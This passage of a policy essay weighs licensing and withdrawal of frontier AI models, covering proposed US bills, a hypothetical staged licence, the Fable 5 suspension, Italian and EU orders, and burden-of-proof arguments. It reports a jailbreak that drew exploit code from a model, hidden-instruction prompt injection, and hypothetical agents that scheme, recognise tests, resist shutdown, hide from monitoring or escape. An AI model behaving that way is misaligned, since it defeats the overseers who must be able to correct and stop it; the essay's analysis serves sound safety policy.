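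The FRONTIER Act covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and officials could raise that number but not lower it. This is a mistake, because a limit that can't be lowered lets more dangerous models through as training methods improve. Warner's bill defines frontier models by what they can do, and would set up a board to work out how to measure this. That definition fits the danger better, but a developer may not know whether the law covers its model until someone tests it.

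| Proposal | Trigger | Evidence | Who decides on release | Possible conditions | If officials don't answer | Expiry | Updated models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's framework | Training above 10²⁵ operations by a company with large AI revenue or spending | Developer's tests and an independent review | The developer, though an agency can act on listed violations | Limits on use or access, in extreme cases | The model stays available | None; new risk report every six months | New public report if the model is materially more capable or has weaker safeguards |
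| OpenAI's blueprint | Public release of the most capable models | CAISI evaluation | The developer | Recommendations only | Release can go ahead after the deadline | None | New evaluation above set thresholds |
| American AI Security Act | First release of a covered model | NSA tests and the developer's records | The developer, once it has carried out the NSA's recommendations | The NSA's recommendations | Release can go ahead after the deadline | None reported | New review after a substantial modification |
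| Warner's bill | Release of a model with dangerous capabilities | NSA access for 21 days | The developer | Voluntary guidance | Release can go ahead | None | No separate rule |
| Senate draft | Release of the most advanced models | Tests, with the tester still in dispute | The government can block | Unsettled | Unsettled | Unsettled | Unsettled |
| FRONTIER Act | Training above 10²⁶ operations, with further duties for large companies | Yearly audits, and assessments by licensed inspectors | The developer, unless the commerce secretary intervenes | Emergency restrictions | Release can go ahead | None; audits recur | New disclosure after a substantial modification |

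Only the American AI Security Act offers something like a conditional approval before release. For instance, the NSA could recommend that a developer block certain cyber functions, and the developer would generally have to comply. Anthropic's framework and the FRONTIER Act let officials restrict a model instead of banning it, but the developer has full permission until a danger becomes apparent. The Senate draft, as reported, allows only approval or refusal. Under OpenAI's blueprint and Warner's bill, officials can only advise.

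None of them has an expiry date, which is a serious gap. Safeguards that withstand every known attack in March may fail by November, once people have found and shared ways around them. If the permission doesn't expire, officials have to notice the failure themselves.

None of these bills had become law by early December 2026, and those that don't pass before the current Congress ends in January will lapse. Democrats will then control both chambers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. It also cites a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act and might go ahead without Obernolte, her Republican co-author. Overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so a compulsory licence would need either many Republican votes or the signature of a president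 whose own order disclaims such a licence.

### What should happen when the deadline passes?

Both OpenAI's blueprint and the American AI Security Act contain a form of default approval. There is a good case for some deadline, because officials who would be blamed for a disaster but not for a delay could otherwise block every model by never acting on applications.

But frontier models change often. Suppose five developers each submit one new model or substantial modification a month, and the NSA can finish 40 reviews a year. It would receive 60 submissions a year, and 20 would go through without a finished review. Those 20 might include harmful models, because a developer that expected a bad result could submit its model when the NSA was busiest. A Congress or president that disliked the law could also defeat it by cutting the review staff, without having to defend the release of any particular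 model.

A better rule would let a developer take only the next small step in releasing a model when the review deadline passes. If the NSA hadn't finished its review after 60 days, the developer could give the model to a few dozen vetted organisations but not to the public. The developer would get some income and gather some evidence during the delay, and a shortage of reviewers would no longer lead to the public release of an untested model. None of the proposals in the table contains such a rule, though a small amendment to the American AI Security Act would add one.

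### How a staged licence would treat one model

Suppose a company called Tollmere trains a model that finds serious flaws in widely used software and can write a working attack for many of them. A regulator with the power to grant permission in steps might set these terms:

| Who can use the model | What Tollmere must show first | How long the permission lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Its own staff, on a closed network | The model can't break out, and outsiders can't steal its parameters | Until outside testers report |
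| 60 organisations that maintain critical software | The outside test results, and a way to cut off any partner | Four months |
| Security firms that pass a check | Partners have fixed most of the serious flaws, and logs show little misuse | One year, renewable |
| The public, with attack functions blocked | Outside attackers rarely get past the safeguards on the exact version for release | One year, renewable |

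The release to the 60 organisations gives defenders time to fix flaws. Say they find 2,000 serious flaws in the first few days and can fix 300 a month. After four months they have fixed 1,200, or 60%. Fixing everything would take almost seven months, so the regulator might extend the stage. But if another company released a similar model in the fifth month, attackers would already have what they needed, and holding Tollmere back would achieve much less. The regulator should therefore consider what attackers can get elsewhere as well as how many flaws remain.

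Before public release, outside testers make 3,000 attempts to get a working attack out of the model, Tollmere, and all fail. By the 3/*n* bound, as many as one attempt in 1,000 could still work. If attackers made 100,000 attempts a month, up to 100 might succeed. A regulator that would accept no more than ten a month should ask for 30,000 attempts without a success, most of which testers would have to automate. The bound holds only for attacks like those tested, so the public licence must also require monitoring after release and state how many detected successes would restrict Tollmere to vetted users again.

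Tollmere will also want to update the model, perhaps every week. It could agree on a test with the regulator in advance, as makers of AI medical devices can with the FDA. A new version that finds at most 10% more flaws in a secret set of programs, and blocks attacks at least as well, could be released without another review. Each new version has to be compared with the one the regulator originally licensed. If Tollmere compared each version only with the last, ten updates of 10% each would produce a model that finds 2.6 times as many flaws, without another review.

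A new function needs new evidence even if the model stays the same. The FRONTIER Act's definition of a substantial modification sensibly includes adding a feature or publishing the parameters. A staged licence could not allow publication at any of the steps above, since Tollmere could never take the model back.

The same model would be handled very differently under the current proposals. Warner's bill would give infrastructure companies as little as 21 days with it, enough to fix about 210 of the 2,000 flaws at the same pace. Under OpenAI's blueprint, CAISI could recommend releasing the model to defenders first, but Tollmere could decline by publishing a refusal. Under the American AI Security Act, the NSA could make that recommendation binding, but if it had not finished its review by day 61, Tollmere could release the model to the public without conditions.

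### Is a model enough like a drug?

In *An FDA for AI?*, a paper from the AI ethics conference AIES, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) doubt that simple approval regulation suits frontier models and identify several places where the comparison with drugs is weak.

One objection is that a drug is a definite product, whereas a model behaves differently with other safeguards, tools or instructions. A regulator can largely address this by licensing a particular deployment, including its safeguards, tools and users, as Tollmere's terms do. Under OpenAI's blueprint, CAISI would also assess the deployed system and its safeguards. This approach requires more licences and leads to more disputes about which changes need a new one.

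Carpenter and Ezell also point out that many people and companies shape an AI system after its developer has finished with it. If another company builds a hacking service on Tollmere's model, Tollmere can detect this and cut the service off, as long as it runs the model itself. The licence could require Tollmere to detect and cut off such services. The objection still holds for open weights, because Tollmere can't cut off people who run their own copies of the model.

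AI can also harm people who never used the product, which Tollmere treats as a reason to restrict attack functions rather than rely on a cap on the number of users.

The hardest objection is that nobody knows how to put a probability on many of the harms people fear from AI, whereas drug regulators can count deaths and compare patients. The FRONTIER Act's standard, for example, requires a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of each, but no one can currently estimate those numbers for loss of control. Starting small doesn't provide them either, since a short trial will probably miss a rare catastrophe.

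For this reason a licence should probably begin with cyber capabilities, where testers can count flaws, attacks and fixes. Carpenter and Ezell recommend learning from other kinds of AI regulation and from better tests before building a full approval system. That is a reason to make evaluations and incident reports compulsory now, and to add licences for other risks as the tests improve. It is a weaker reason to delay licensing for cyber capabilities, because agents have already broken into other companies' systems.

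A licence could also protect the companies that already have one from competition. Khan calls the compulsory audits and evaluations in OpenAI's plan a "tollbooth" for a start-up trying to reach the frontier. Thresholds based on revenue or spending would exempt most small firms, but a firm would have to start paying just as it began to compete with OpenAI and Anthropic. The government could pay for the evaluations instead. This would cost little because there are so few frontier developers, and it would also stop companies from choosing a lenient evaluator.

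### Would a licence survive in court?

The First Amendment makes American courts very suspicious of prior restraints, which are rules that require official permission before someone can speak. A developer could argue that a model's parameters and answers are speech, so requiring a licence to release them is unconstitutional.

The law on this is unsettled. In *Bernstein* (1999), a federal appeals panel held that the government could not require a licence to export encryption source code, but the court withdrew the decision for a rehearing that never took place. In *Corley* (2001), another appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking protected DVDs was speech, but upheld an order against posting it because the order targeted what the program did. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida hearing a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide declined, at that early stage, to hold that a chatbot's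 output was speech.

Tollmere's licence would be easier to defend under *Corley* than a licence for a model that might explain how to make a virus more contagious, because restricting software that breaks into computers limits an action rather than what people can read. The government would have a strong interest in preventing a biological attack, but a court would probably demand much better evidence that restricting such explanations was necessary.

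The procedure also matters. *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 Supreme Court case, required film censors to decide quickly and, if they wanted to stop a film, to go to court themselves and carry the burden of proof. *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002) held that a permit system for park events didn't need those safeguards because officials weren't judging what people would say. The officials still needed clear standards against which a court could check their decisions.

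If judges treated a model licence like film censorship, affirmative safety would be hard to uphold, since the government would have to prove the danger. Anthropic's option of making the agency sue fits *Freedman* well for this reason. If judges treated the licence like a park permit, the developer could still bear the burden of proof, provided the law defined which models it covered and which results were good enough. A compulsory version of the White House's August framework would be hard to defend under either approach because its definitions are vague.

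A short deadline would also help in court. The agency need not grant full approval by then, but a judge might reasonably ask why a developer that had waited 60 days could still reach only a few dozen customers. The agency would then need to give its reasons and a date for the next decision.

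## Can an approval be withdrawn once an AI system is in use?

An approval can be withdrawn if the developer runs the system on its own servers, but this is barely possible if anyone can download the system. Suppose the health agency discovers that Larkfield's AI keeps missing kidney damage. The agency needs the legal power to withdraw its approval, and a quick procedure that still lets Larkfield challenge the agency's reading of the data. Larkfield needs a technical way to turn the AI off at every pharmacy. The agency also has to accept that thousands of patients will need a doctor to renew their prescriptions the next morning.

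### How Fable 5 went offline

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026, and gave Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, including those in the United States and on Anthropic's staff. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone that night. It left its older models running.

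Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Officials had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. In response to their prompts, Fable identified several software flaws and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

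Anthropic objected the same evening. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argues that a narrow bypass does not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and that the same standard would stop every developer from releasing new models. The company later gave the exploit task to eight other models, and all of them, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could do it. If those tests were sound, attackers who lost access to Fable could get the same capability elsewhere. The government could reply that people who had found one gap might soon find a worse one, but that risk was a better reason to investigate than to shut the model down. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked Lutnick to lift the restrictions.

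On 26 June, after two weeks of talks, Commerce let Mythos 5 return to a list of approved US organisations. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that the list included over 100 companies and federal agencies. The version with fewer safeguards came back first, which makes sense because officials knew who would be using it. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned to the public on 1 July.

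By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. CAISI, the government's testing centre, tested both the old and the new safeguards, and Anthropic says the centre's researchers found both extraordinarily strong. If so, it is hard to see why the old safeguards justified a shutdown, especially since Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, pointed to CAISI when Congress asked who had assessed the risk.

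Lutnick also attached conditions to the models' return. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Commerce can reimpose the controls if Anthropic breaks these commitments or circumstances change.

### What the Fable case shows

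American law doesn't require approval for a frontier model, so Commerce had no formal approval to withdraw. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable before its launch and approved the release. Even if that is right, the approval was informal and didn't protect the company three days later. The case therefore can't show whether officials would enforce the terms of a licence. The arrangement was closer to a provisional approval at the end than at the start, because Anthropic now had duties to meet and the government had said when it might step in again.

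The case shows that a developer can switch off a hosted model within hours. But the government had barred only foreigners from using the model, and Anthropic's controls were too crude to exclude them alone, so Americans lost access too.

Commerce's legal power to issue the order was doubtful. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Commerce relied on its power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and on its power to require a licence when an export might reach military intelligence users in particular countries. But Commerce had said in published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely, without receiving the technology or source code, is not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to let the department regulate remote access, which suggests that it didn't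 already have that power. The the second power is also a strange basis for an order covering every foreigner in the world, because it concerns only particular countries.

On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, but Commerce lifted the controls a week later.

Commerce's procedure was fast and not very fair. It acted in an evening, while the FDA took two and a half years to remove Makena after proposing to do so. Anthropic says the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. According to S&P Global (2026), Kessler told Congress that other departments hadn't reviewed the decision and didn't need to. He added that AI companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow the supposedly voluntary path in the June executive order.

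Anthropic has since proposed a scale for judging how serious a bypass is, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score four things:

- how far the bypass takes an attacker beyond what existing tools can do;
- how many kinds of attack it works for;
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack;
- how easily other people could find it.

Based on Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would score very low on the first. A regulator could use such a scale to announce in advance which scores would lead to a warning, a restriction or a suspension. The regulator should set those levels itself, because it might have to suspend some of the companies drafting the scale.

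The government was clearly willing to accept the disruption, but it was already in a bitter dispute with Anthropic over military use of its models. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that some observers saw the order as another punishment. We can infer little from the order about whether officials would shut down a model from a company they liked, or one that hospitals had relied on for years.

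### Italy's two orders

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, had already taken a chatbot offline when it ordered OpenAI on 30 March 2023 to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. It objected that OpenAI hadn't told people how it used their data, had no legal basis for collecting so much of it to train its models, gave out false information about people, and didn't check users' ages. As with Fable, the order didn't explicitly demand a shutdown, but OpenAI blocked access to ChatGPT from Italy because the chatbot can't answer people without processing what they type.

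The Garante then published a list of what OpenAI had to change. OpenAI explained more clearly how it used data, gave people a way to object to training on their data, and added an age check. ChatGPT returned on 28 April, about four weeks after the block. This was a better procedure than the one Anthropic faced, because the regulator gave its reasons at the start and soon published the conditions for lifting the block.

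The block was also easy to avoid. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) found that Italians used tools to bypass internet restrictions significantly more after the block began.

In the second case, the Garante asked the Chinese developer DeepSeek in January 2025 what personal data it collected and where it stored the data. DeepSeek's app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores the next day. The companies behind it replied that they didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to them. On 30 January the Garante ordered them to stop processing Italians' data, with immediate effect and no end date.

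The Garante could bargain with OpenAI because OpenAI wanted to keep doing business in Italy. It had much less leverage over DeepSeek, which denied operating there. Apple and Google could remove DeepSeek's app from their stores, but DeepSeek had also published the parameters of its R1 model. An Italian company could download R1 and run it on its own computers without sending any data to China. That would avoid the privacy problem behind the order, but if the Garante had been worried about what the model could do, the order would have achieved almost nothing.

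### Withdrawal and recall in European law

The EU's AI Act uses "withdrawal" in a narrower sense than the removal of a permission. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3*, withdrawing a system means keeping it from reaching more customers. Recalling it means getting it back, taking it out of service or disabling it for organisations that already have it. If 300 employers use Pellworth's hiring tool, a withdrawal stops other employers from getting it, while a recall stops those 300 from using it.

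The European Commission's *Article 79* page sets out what a national authority can do:

1. If it has good reason to think that a system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it checks whether the system complies with the Act.
2. If the system doesn't comply, the authority orders the company to correct, withdraw or recall it, within 15 working days at most.
3. If the company doesn't do enough, the authority can restrict or ban the system in its own country, or have it withdrawn or recalled.
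4. The Commission and other member states then have three months to object. If nobody does, the Act treats the measure as justified.

This procedure is sensible because it gives the company a short time to fix the problem and lets the authority act without waiting for the rest of Europe. It has applied since 2 August 2026, but there are few rules a hiring tool could break until the main duties begin in December 2027.

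Once those duties apply, an authority that finds a risk in a high-risk system must require the company to remove that risk under the European Commission's *Article 82*, even if the system has passed its conformity assessment and complies with the Act. Pellworth will also have to correct, withdraw, disable or recall its tool immediately, without waiting for an order, if it has reason to think the tool breaks the rules.

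The European Commission, rather than national authorities, oversees frontier models. *Article 93* allows the Commission to request that the developer of a general-purpose model restrict, withdraw or recall it. A developer that ignores the request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's AI Office can first discuss the problem with the developer. If the developer of one of the most powerful models offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make that promise binding and close the matter. This gives the EU a middle option that Commerce lacked in June, though the talks could drag on while the model stays in use.

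### The AI Kill Switch Act

In the United States, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill in July 2026 that would create a shutdown power designed for AI. In *AI is already too powerful*, Lieu (2026) calls the Fable order a "blunt trade instrument" that offers no option between inaction and a worldwide shutdown.

Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), the Department of Homeland Security would require large AI companies to be able to stop a model from running, cut off all its users, or suspend particular accounts. The department would also have to consider requiring milder options, such as slowing the model down, disabling one of its functions, or moving customers to an earlier version. After an incident, the department could order a company to take proportionate action. A company that defied an emergency order could face penalties of up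 to $20 million a day.

A company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. If the department didn't answer within five days, the company would lose that appeal and could go to a federal court. Silence would therefore keep the model off, the reverse of default approval. This is reasonable in an emergency, and it would prevent a company from gaining time by appealing, as the makers of Makena and Translarna did. But the bill sets no end date for an order. If orders lapsed after 30 days unless a court extended them, the department couldn't leave a mistaken one in place indefinitely.

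The bill's main weakness is that the department could act only after a "covered incident" had occurred. These include cases where an AI interferes with its own shutdown, hides its actions from monitoring, pursues goals nobody intended, or unintentionally causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. The bypass that Amazon's researchers found in Fable probably wouldn't count, because it was a way for people to misuse the model. Lieu's own example, the break-in at Hugging Face, might not count either. The bill excludes anything that happens in structured testing, and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the break-in began inside a test of an unreleased model.

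The bill also covers only companies that earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. If "the technology" means the particular model, a new model would be exempt until at least the following January, and Fable 5 would have been exempt in June. The department could change these definitions by rule, and it should, because people know least about the newest models.

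The idea has support in both parties. MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option* reports that Brett Guthrie, a Republican, also wants developers to have a kill switch. In late November the bill was still in committee.

### Finding every copy

A legal order can only stop the copies that someone is able to reach.

| Where the model is | How to stop it | What may survive |
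|---|---|---|
| The developer's servers | The developer stops answering requests | Anything people already made with it, such as attack code |
| Another company's cloud | The cloud company also blocks it | Access through any cloud company that is slow to act |
| A customer's own machines | The software stops when its licence key runs out | Copies from which someone has removed the check |
| Models derived from it | The developer shuts down every version it runs | Models that others trained on its answers |
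| Open weights | Websites delete the files, and hosting companies stop running the model | Every copy that people have downloaded |

The developer of a hosted model can restrict its use without shutting it down. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) describes how a developer could limit who uses the model, how often, with which functions and for what purposes, and keep a full shutdown as the last resort. It recommends that developers keep control over access so that these steps remain possible. The plan doesn't cover open models because nobody could enforce most of the restrictions on them.

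Suppose a hospital runs Larkfield's AI on its own machines because it doesn't want patients' data to leave the building. Larkfield can build expiry into the software by supplying a key that works for seven days and sending a new one each week. If the agency withdraws its permission, Larkfield stops sending keys and the AI stops working within a week. A fault at Larkfield could also leave the hospital without the AI, so the key needs a few days to spare. The agency would still need a right to inspect, because a dishonest customer could remove the key check.

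Derived models are harder to withdraw. If a security firm adapts Tollmere's model on Tollmere's servers, Tollmere can shut down the adapted version along with the original. But another company might collect a million of the model's answers and use them to train a smaller model. That model contains none of Tollmere's parameters, and Tollmere may not know it exists. It may also lack the dangerous ability that led to the order. A regulator should test it separately instead of assuming it is as dangerous as the original.

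If 10,000 people have downloaded an open-weight model and 99% of them obey an order to delete it, 100 copies remain, and anyone who kept one can publish it again. A government can still restrict access to the largest open models. These need expensive hardware, so most people use them through hosting companies, which the government can order to stop offering them. That would protect ordinary users from a model that gives bad medical advice. It would do much less against a criminal group or foreign government that could afford its own hardware. For dangers of that kind, the regulator has to decide before the developer publishes the weights.

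### When users want the model back

People come to depend on a system quickly. Legion LegalTech sued over a model that had been on sale for three days. Some European lawmakers called the Fable shutdown a "kill switch" in American hands and argued that the EU needed its own AI.

OpenAI faced this problem without any government order. When it launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu. Many users complained that the new model was colder, and some said they had lost a friend. Within a day, chief executive Sam Altman promised to restore GPT-4o for paying subscribers, and OpenAI did so within a week, even though the replacement was more capable. A regulator doesn't have to please subscribers, but politicians would hear the same complaints, and users might be left with a worse replacement or none.

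OpenAI tried again in early 2026, giving two weeks' notice before it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. By its own count, only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. So a system can be withdrawn even when people depend on it if they have time to move to something else, which an emergency order doesn't give them.

Some of the work therefore has to happen before anything goes wrong. When Anthropic suspended access to Fable, its customers could switch to Claude Opus 4.8, but Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned them to check that a substitute met their own testing rules and their promises to clients. They also had to find every internal tool that called Fable without the tool's users knowing.

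O'Brien and colleagues recommend that developers agree with customers in advance that such interruptions may happen. A regulator could go further and make a working fallback a condition of approval. Larkfield could switch its AI off for one announced day a year while doctors handled the renewals. If the clinics couldn't cope, the agency would know that it couldn't safely withdraw its permission. It could then stop Larkfield from adding patients until the clinics could cope.

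## Do provisional approvals keep the burden of proof on the developer?

A provisional approval keeps the burden of proof on the developer if the approval ends when the promised evidence doesn't arrive. Suppose Larkfield's two years are up, and it has compared hospital admissions for only half the patients it promised to study. The burden stays with Larkfield if it now has to stop selling its AI, but moves to the health agency if Larkfield can keep selling until the agency shows that the AI does harm.

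Some people think early permission nearly always moves the burden in this way. Others reply that some evidence comes only from use, so nobody can prove everything in advance. A compromise is to allow a limited release if the developer first proves that the limited release is safe.

### Does early permission reverse the burden?

Wasil and colleagues define affirmative safety as more than an absence of clear evidence of danger. They don't discuss provisional approval, but their standard is hard to reconcile with letting a company keep its permission as long as nothing goes visibly wrong. They quote the physicist Richard Feynman on the space shuttle Challenger, which broke up in 1986 after a seal failed. Engineers had seen damaged seals on earlier flights, and Feynman wrote that surviving those flights didn't guarantee the next one would be safe unless engineers completely understood the danger.

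In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) make a related criticism of safety cases for frontier AI. They argue that developers too often call a model safe to release because they can't find anything wrong with it at that point. Aircraft are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, and testing is only one part of the argument for their safety. Feakins and colleagues want a safety case to run from the start of development until the developer retires the system.

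The practical objection is that regulators find it much harder to withdraw approval than to refuse it, as the Makena dispute showed.

But the law can decide who loses when the evidence is unclear. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, an August 2026 blueprint from the American advocacy group ARI, puts the burden on different sides in different disputes. If officials and a developer disagree about whether a safeguard is good enough, development or deployment should stop until they settle it, so doubt counts against the developer. An emergency order against a model, however, would lapse after 72 hours unless the government went to court, where it would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. Early permission therefore doesn't have to shift the burden away from the developer, although the pressure from customers remains regardless of the law.

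### Can the developer prove everything in advance?

Traditional safety cases assume that engineers can specify a system, list its hazards and then leave the design alone. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains why these assumptions fail for modern AI. Developers discover many of a model's capabilities after training it. Some failures appear only in tests that resemble real use, such as when a model obeys instructions an attacker has hidden in a document. The underlying model may also change after release. Lee and colleagues therefore propose safety cases that developers keep updating with results from tests and monitoring.

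This is a strong argument against demanding complete evidence before release, but a weaker one for releasing a system early, because a test can resemble real use without involving real customers. For example, Larkfield can hide instructions in a fake prescription and see what its AI does.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) notes that even use after release can't supply complete evidence about rare failures. So although a developer can't prove everything before release, it should prove what it can by then.

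### Proving only the next stage

Airliners have the same problem. One type of aircraft may make 100 million to a billion flights in its lifetime, but only about 1,000 test flights before a regulator certifies it. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, argue that the regulator at first needs confidence only in perhaps the first six months of flights, when few of the aircraft are flying. If those months pass without a failure, they support confidence in the next six, with a larger fleet. They offered this as an explanation of how certification already works, and proposed experiments to check it.

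Let *p* be the probability that the software has no dangerous fault, and *q* the chance that faulty software fails on any one flight. The chance of *n* flights without a failure is then

p + (1 − p)(1 − q)ⁿ.

This never drops below *p*, however many flights there are. The regulator doesn't know *q*, so it uses the value that gives the worst prediction consistent with *p* and the flights so far.

In Larkfield's case, suppose its laboratory work justifies 90% confidence that the AI has no fault that could kill a patient, and the AI then handles 1,000 renewals without killing anyone. In the worst case, the chance of at least one fatal failure is about 2.6% over the next 1,000 renewals and about 7% over the next 10,000. If Larkfield had started with 50% confidence, the worst-case chance for the next 1,000 would be 17%, and with 10% confidence it would be 52%. A developer that did less work before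 the first stage can therefore justify only a much smaller next stage with the same clean record.

*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) likewise concludes that road tests need support from very strong earlier evidence. It suggests getting some of that evidence from a separate safety system that engineers can check by conventional methods. Larkfield could put a simple program between its AI and the pharmacy to block any drug that isn't on the approved list. Larkfield could test that program thoroughly even if it can't predict everything the AI will write.

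Engineers have since developed this approach for self-driving cars. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes "confidence bootstrapping", in which the rules for each stage depend on a cautious prediction of how long the cars will drive without a failure.

Evidence from one stage is less useful if the next stage changes the conditions. In a worked example in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026), a car has handled 200 driving scenarios in new conditions without a failure. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old conditions raises confidence only from 84.4% to about 89.9%, and further driving in the old conditions would add very little. The new conditions in this example were slightly easier than the old ones, so a developer that widens what an AI may do should expect its old results to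 help even less.

*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) says that if the evidence for an AI system doesn't cover a wider use, such as advising patients without a clinician, the institution should gather more evidence, narrow the use or stop relying on the system.

### Five tests of a permission

Five questions can help decide whether a particular permission keeps the burden on the developer:

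1. Did the developer show that the first stage was safe?
2. Do the limits bound the possible harm?
3. Has someone named the missing evidence and set a date for it?
4. Does silence or delay end the permission?
5. Can the regulator withdraw the permission in practice?

The evidence for the first stage has to match the people and safeguards involved. Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model couldn't cause severe harm by scheming (secretly pursuing goals its developer didn't intend). The argument covered use inside Google, but as *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) points out, a customer gets the model without Google's oversight, so the argument doesn't carry over to customers' use.

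*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), which reviews the same case, recommends that reviewers find out how long a safety case stays valid and why. It also recommends that the case explain which behaviour would invalidate it. This matters because the argument depends on the model lacking abilities that developers are trying to improve, such as awareness of its own situation.

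*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026) describes how aviation applies a good default rule to the software tools that engineers use when certifying aircraft. If a tool's environment changes, its approval lapses unless the applicant shows that the new environment is equivalent. If the tool itself changes, the applicant must requalify the affected parts.

The table applies the five questions to the main pathways.

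| Pathway | First stage shown safe? | Harm bounded? | Missing evidence named and dated? | Does delay end it? | Withdrawal in practice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerated drug approval (US) | Partly: trials are often small and measure a surrogate | No: every eligible patient can take the drug | Yes: the FDA can set a study and a completion date | No: the approval has no end date | Slow: Makena kept its approval for four years after its failed study |
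| Low-power reactor licence | Yes: the company must prove its case for low power | Yes: the reactor holds far less dangerous material | Partly: off-site plans must come before full power, with no deadline | No, but delay keeps the reactor at low power | Yes, although a tested reactor stays radioactive |
| Drone waivers | Mostly: applicants show safety, but police can use a checklist | Mostly: a crash harms only people nearby | Rarely: some operators report flights, others only incidents | Yes for the quick police waiver, after four years | Probably: an operator can ground its drones quickly |
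| Financial sandboxes (UK) | Yes: firms meet requirements in proportion to the test | Mostly: the FCA caps customers and may require refunds | Yes: firms agree a test plan and owe a final report | Mostly: tests have a fixed length | Yes while the test is small: every firm has an exit plan |
| EU real-world tests | Weakly: officials see a plan, and silence can approve it | Mostly: decisions must be reversible, with exceptions | Yes: the plan sets the aims, and conformity must come before sale | Yes outside sandboxes: after six months, or 12 with an extension | Probably: authorities can stop a test, but have little experience |
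| Voluntary staged release of AI | Unclear: the developer judges its own evidence | Varies: vetting users does nothing about escapes by internal agents | Rarely: OpenAI named no result that would delay GPT-5.6 | No: the developer can widen access at any time | Yes for hosted models, no for open weights |

The low-power licence is the best at keeping the burden of proof on the developer. The company has to prove that running the reactor at low power is safe, and if it doesn't produce the rest of the evidence, it can't sell much electricity. The British financial sandbox also does this well, because a firm can't expand simply by waiting.

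Under accelerated approval, a missed deadline doesn't stop sales, so the process is weakest at the end. The EU's tests are weakest at the start, when an authority's failure to respond can count as approval.

The importance of each answer depends on the possible harm, so the answers don't add up to a score. An end date can make up for thin evidence if the harm is reversible, as when a recruiter can reconsider a rejected applicant. If the first stage could help somebody build a weapon, the limits and the initial evidence matter most, because an end date can't make up for thin evidence there.

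### What if the first stage could cause the catastrophe?

Suppose Tollmere wants to build an agent that can plan months ahead. Some of its engineers fear that the agent could escape and copy itself onto computers nobody can trace. One escape would be enough to cause the harm, so capping the number of users or withdrawing permission afterwards wouldn't help. The agent might also recognise tests and behave well until it had a real opportunity to escape. The danger could begin during training, before Tollmere has any customers.

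Learning from use doesn't work in this case. Wasil and colleagues suggest, for illustration, that regulators accept at most a 1 in 100,000 risk of AI systems escaping human control on a large scale. To show from trials alone that the risk of escape in one run was that low, Tollmere would need about 300,000 independent runs without an escape, by the 3/*n* bound. If the true risk were 1 in 1,000, Tollmere should expect about 300 escapes in that many runs.

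Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Regulating advanced artificial agents* that developers shouldn't be permitted to build sufficiently capable agents of this kind, because testing is unlikely to reveal their dangerous tendencies. This is the strictest application of affirmative safety, and it works even if nobody can estimate the risk. But it is hard to decide, before an agent is built, whether it would be capable enough to fall under the ban.

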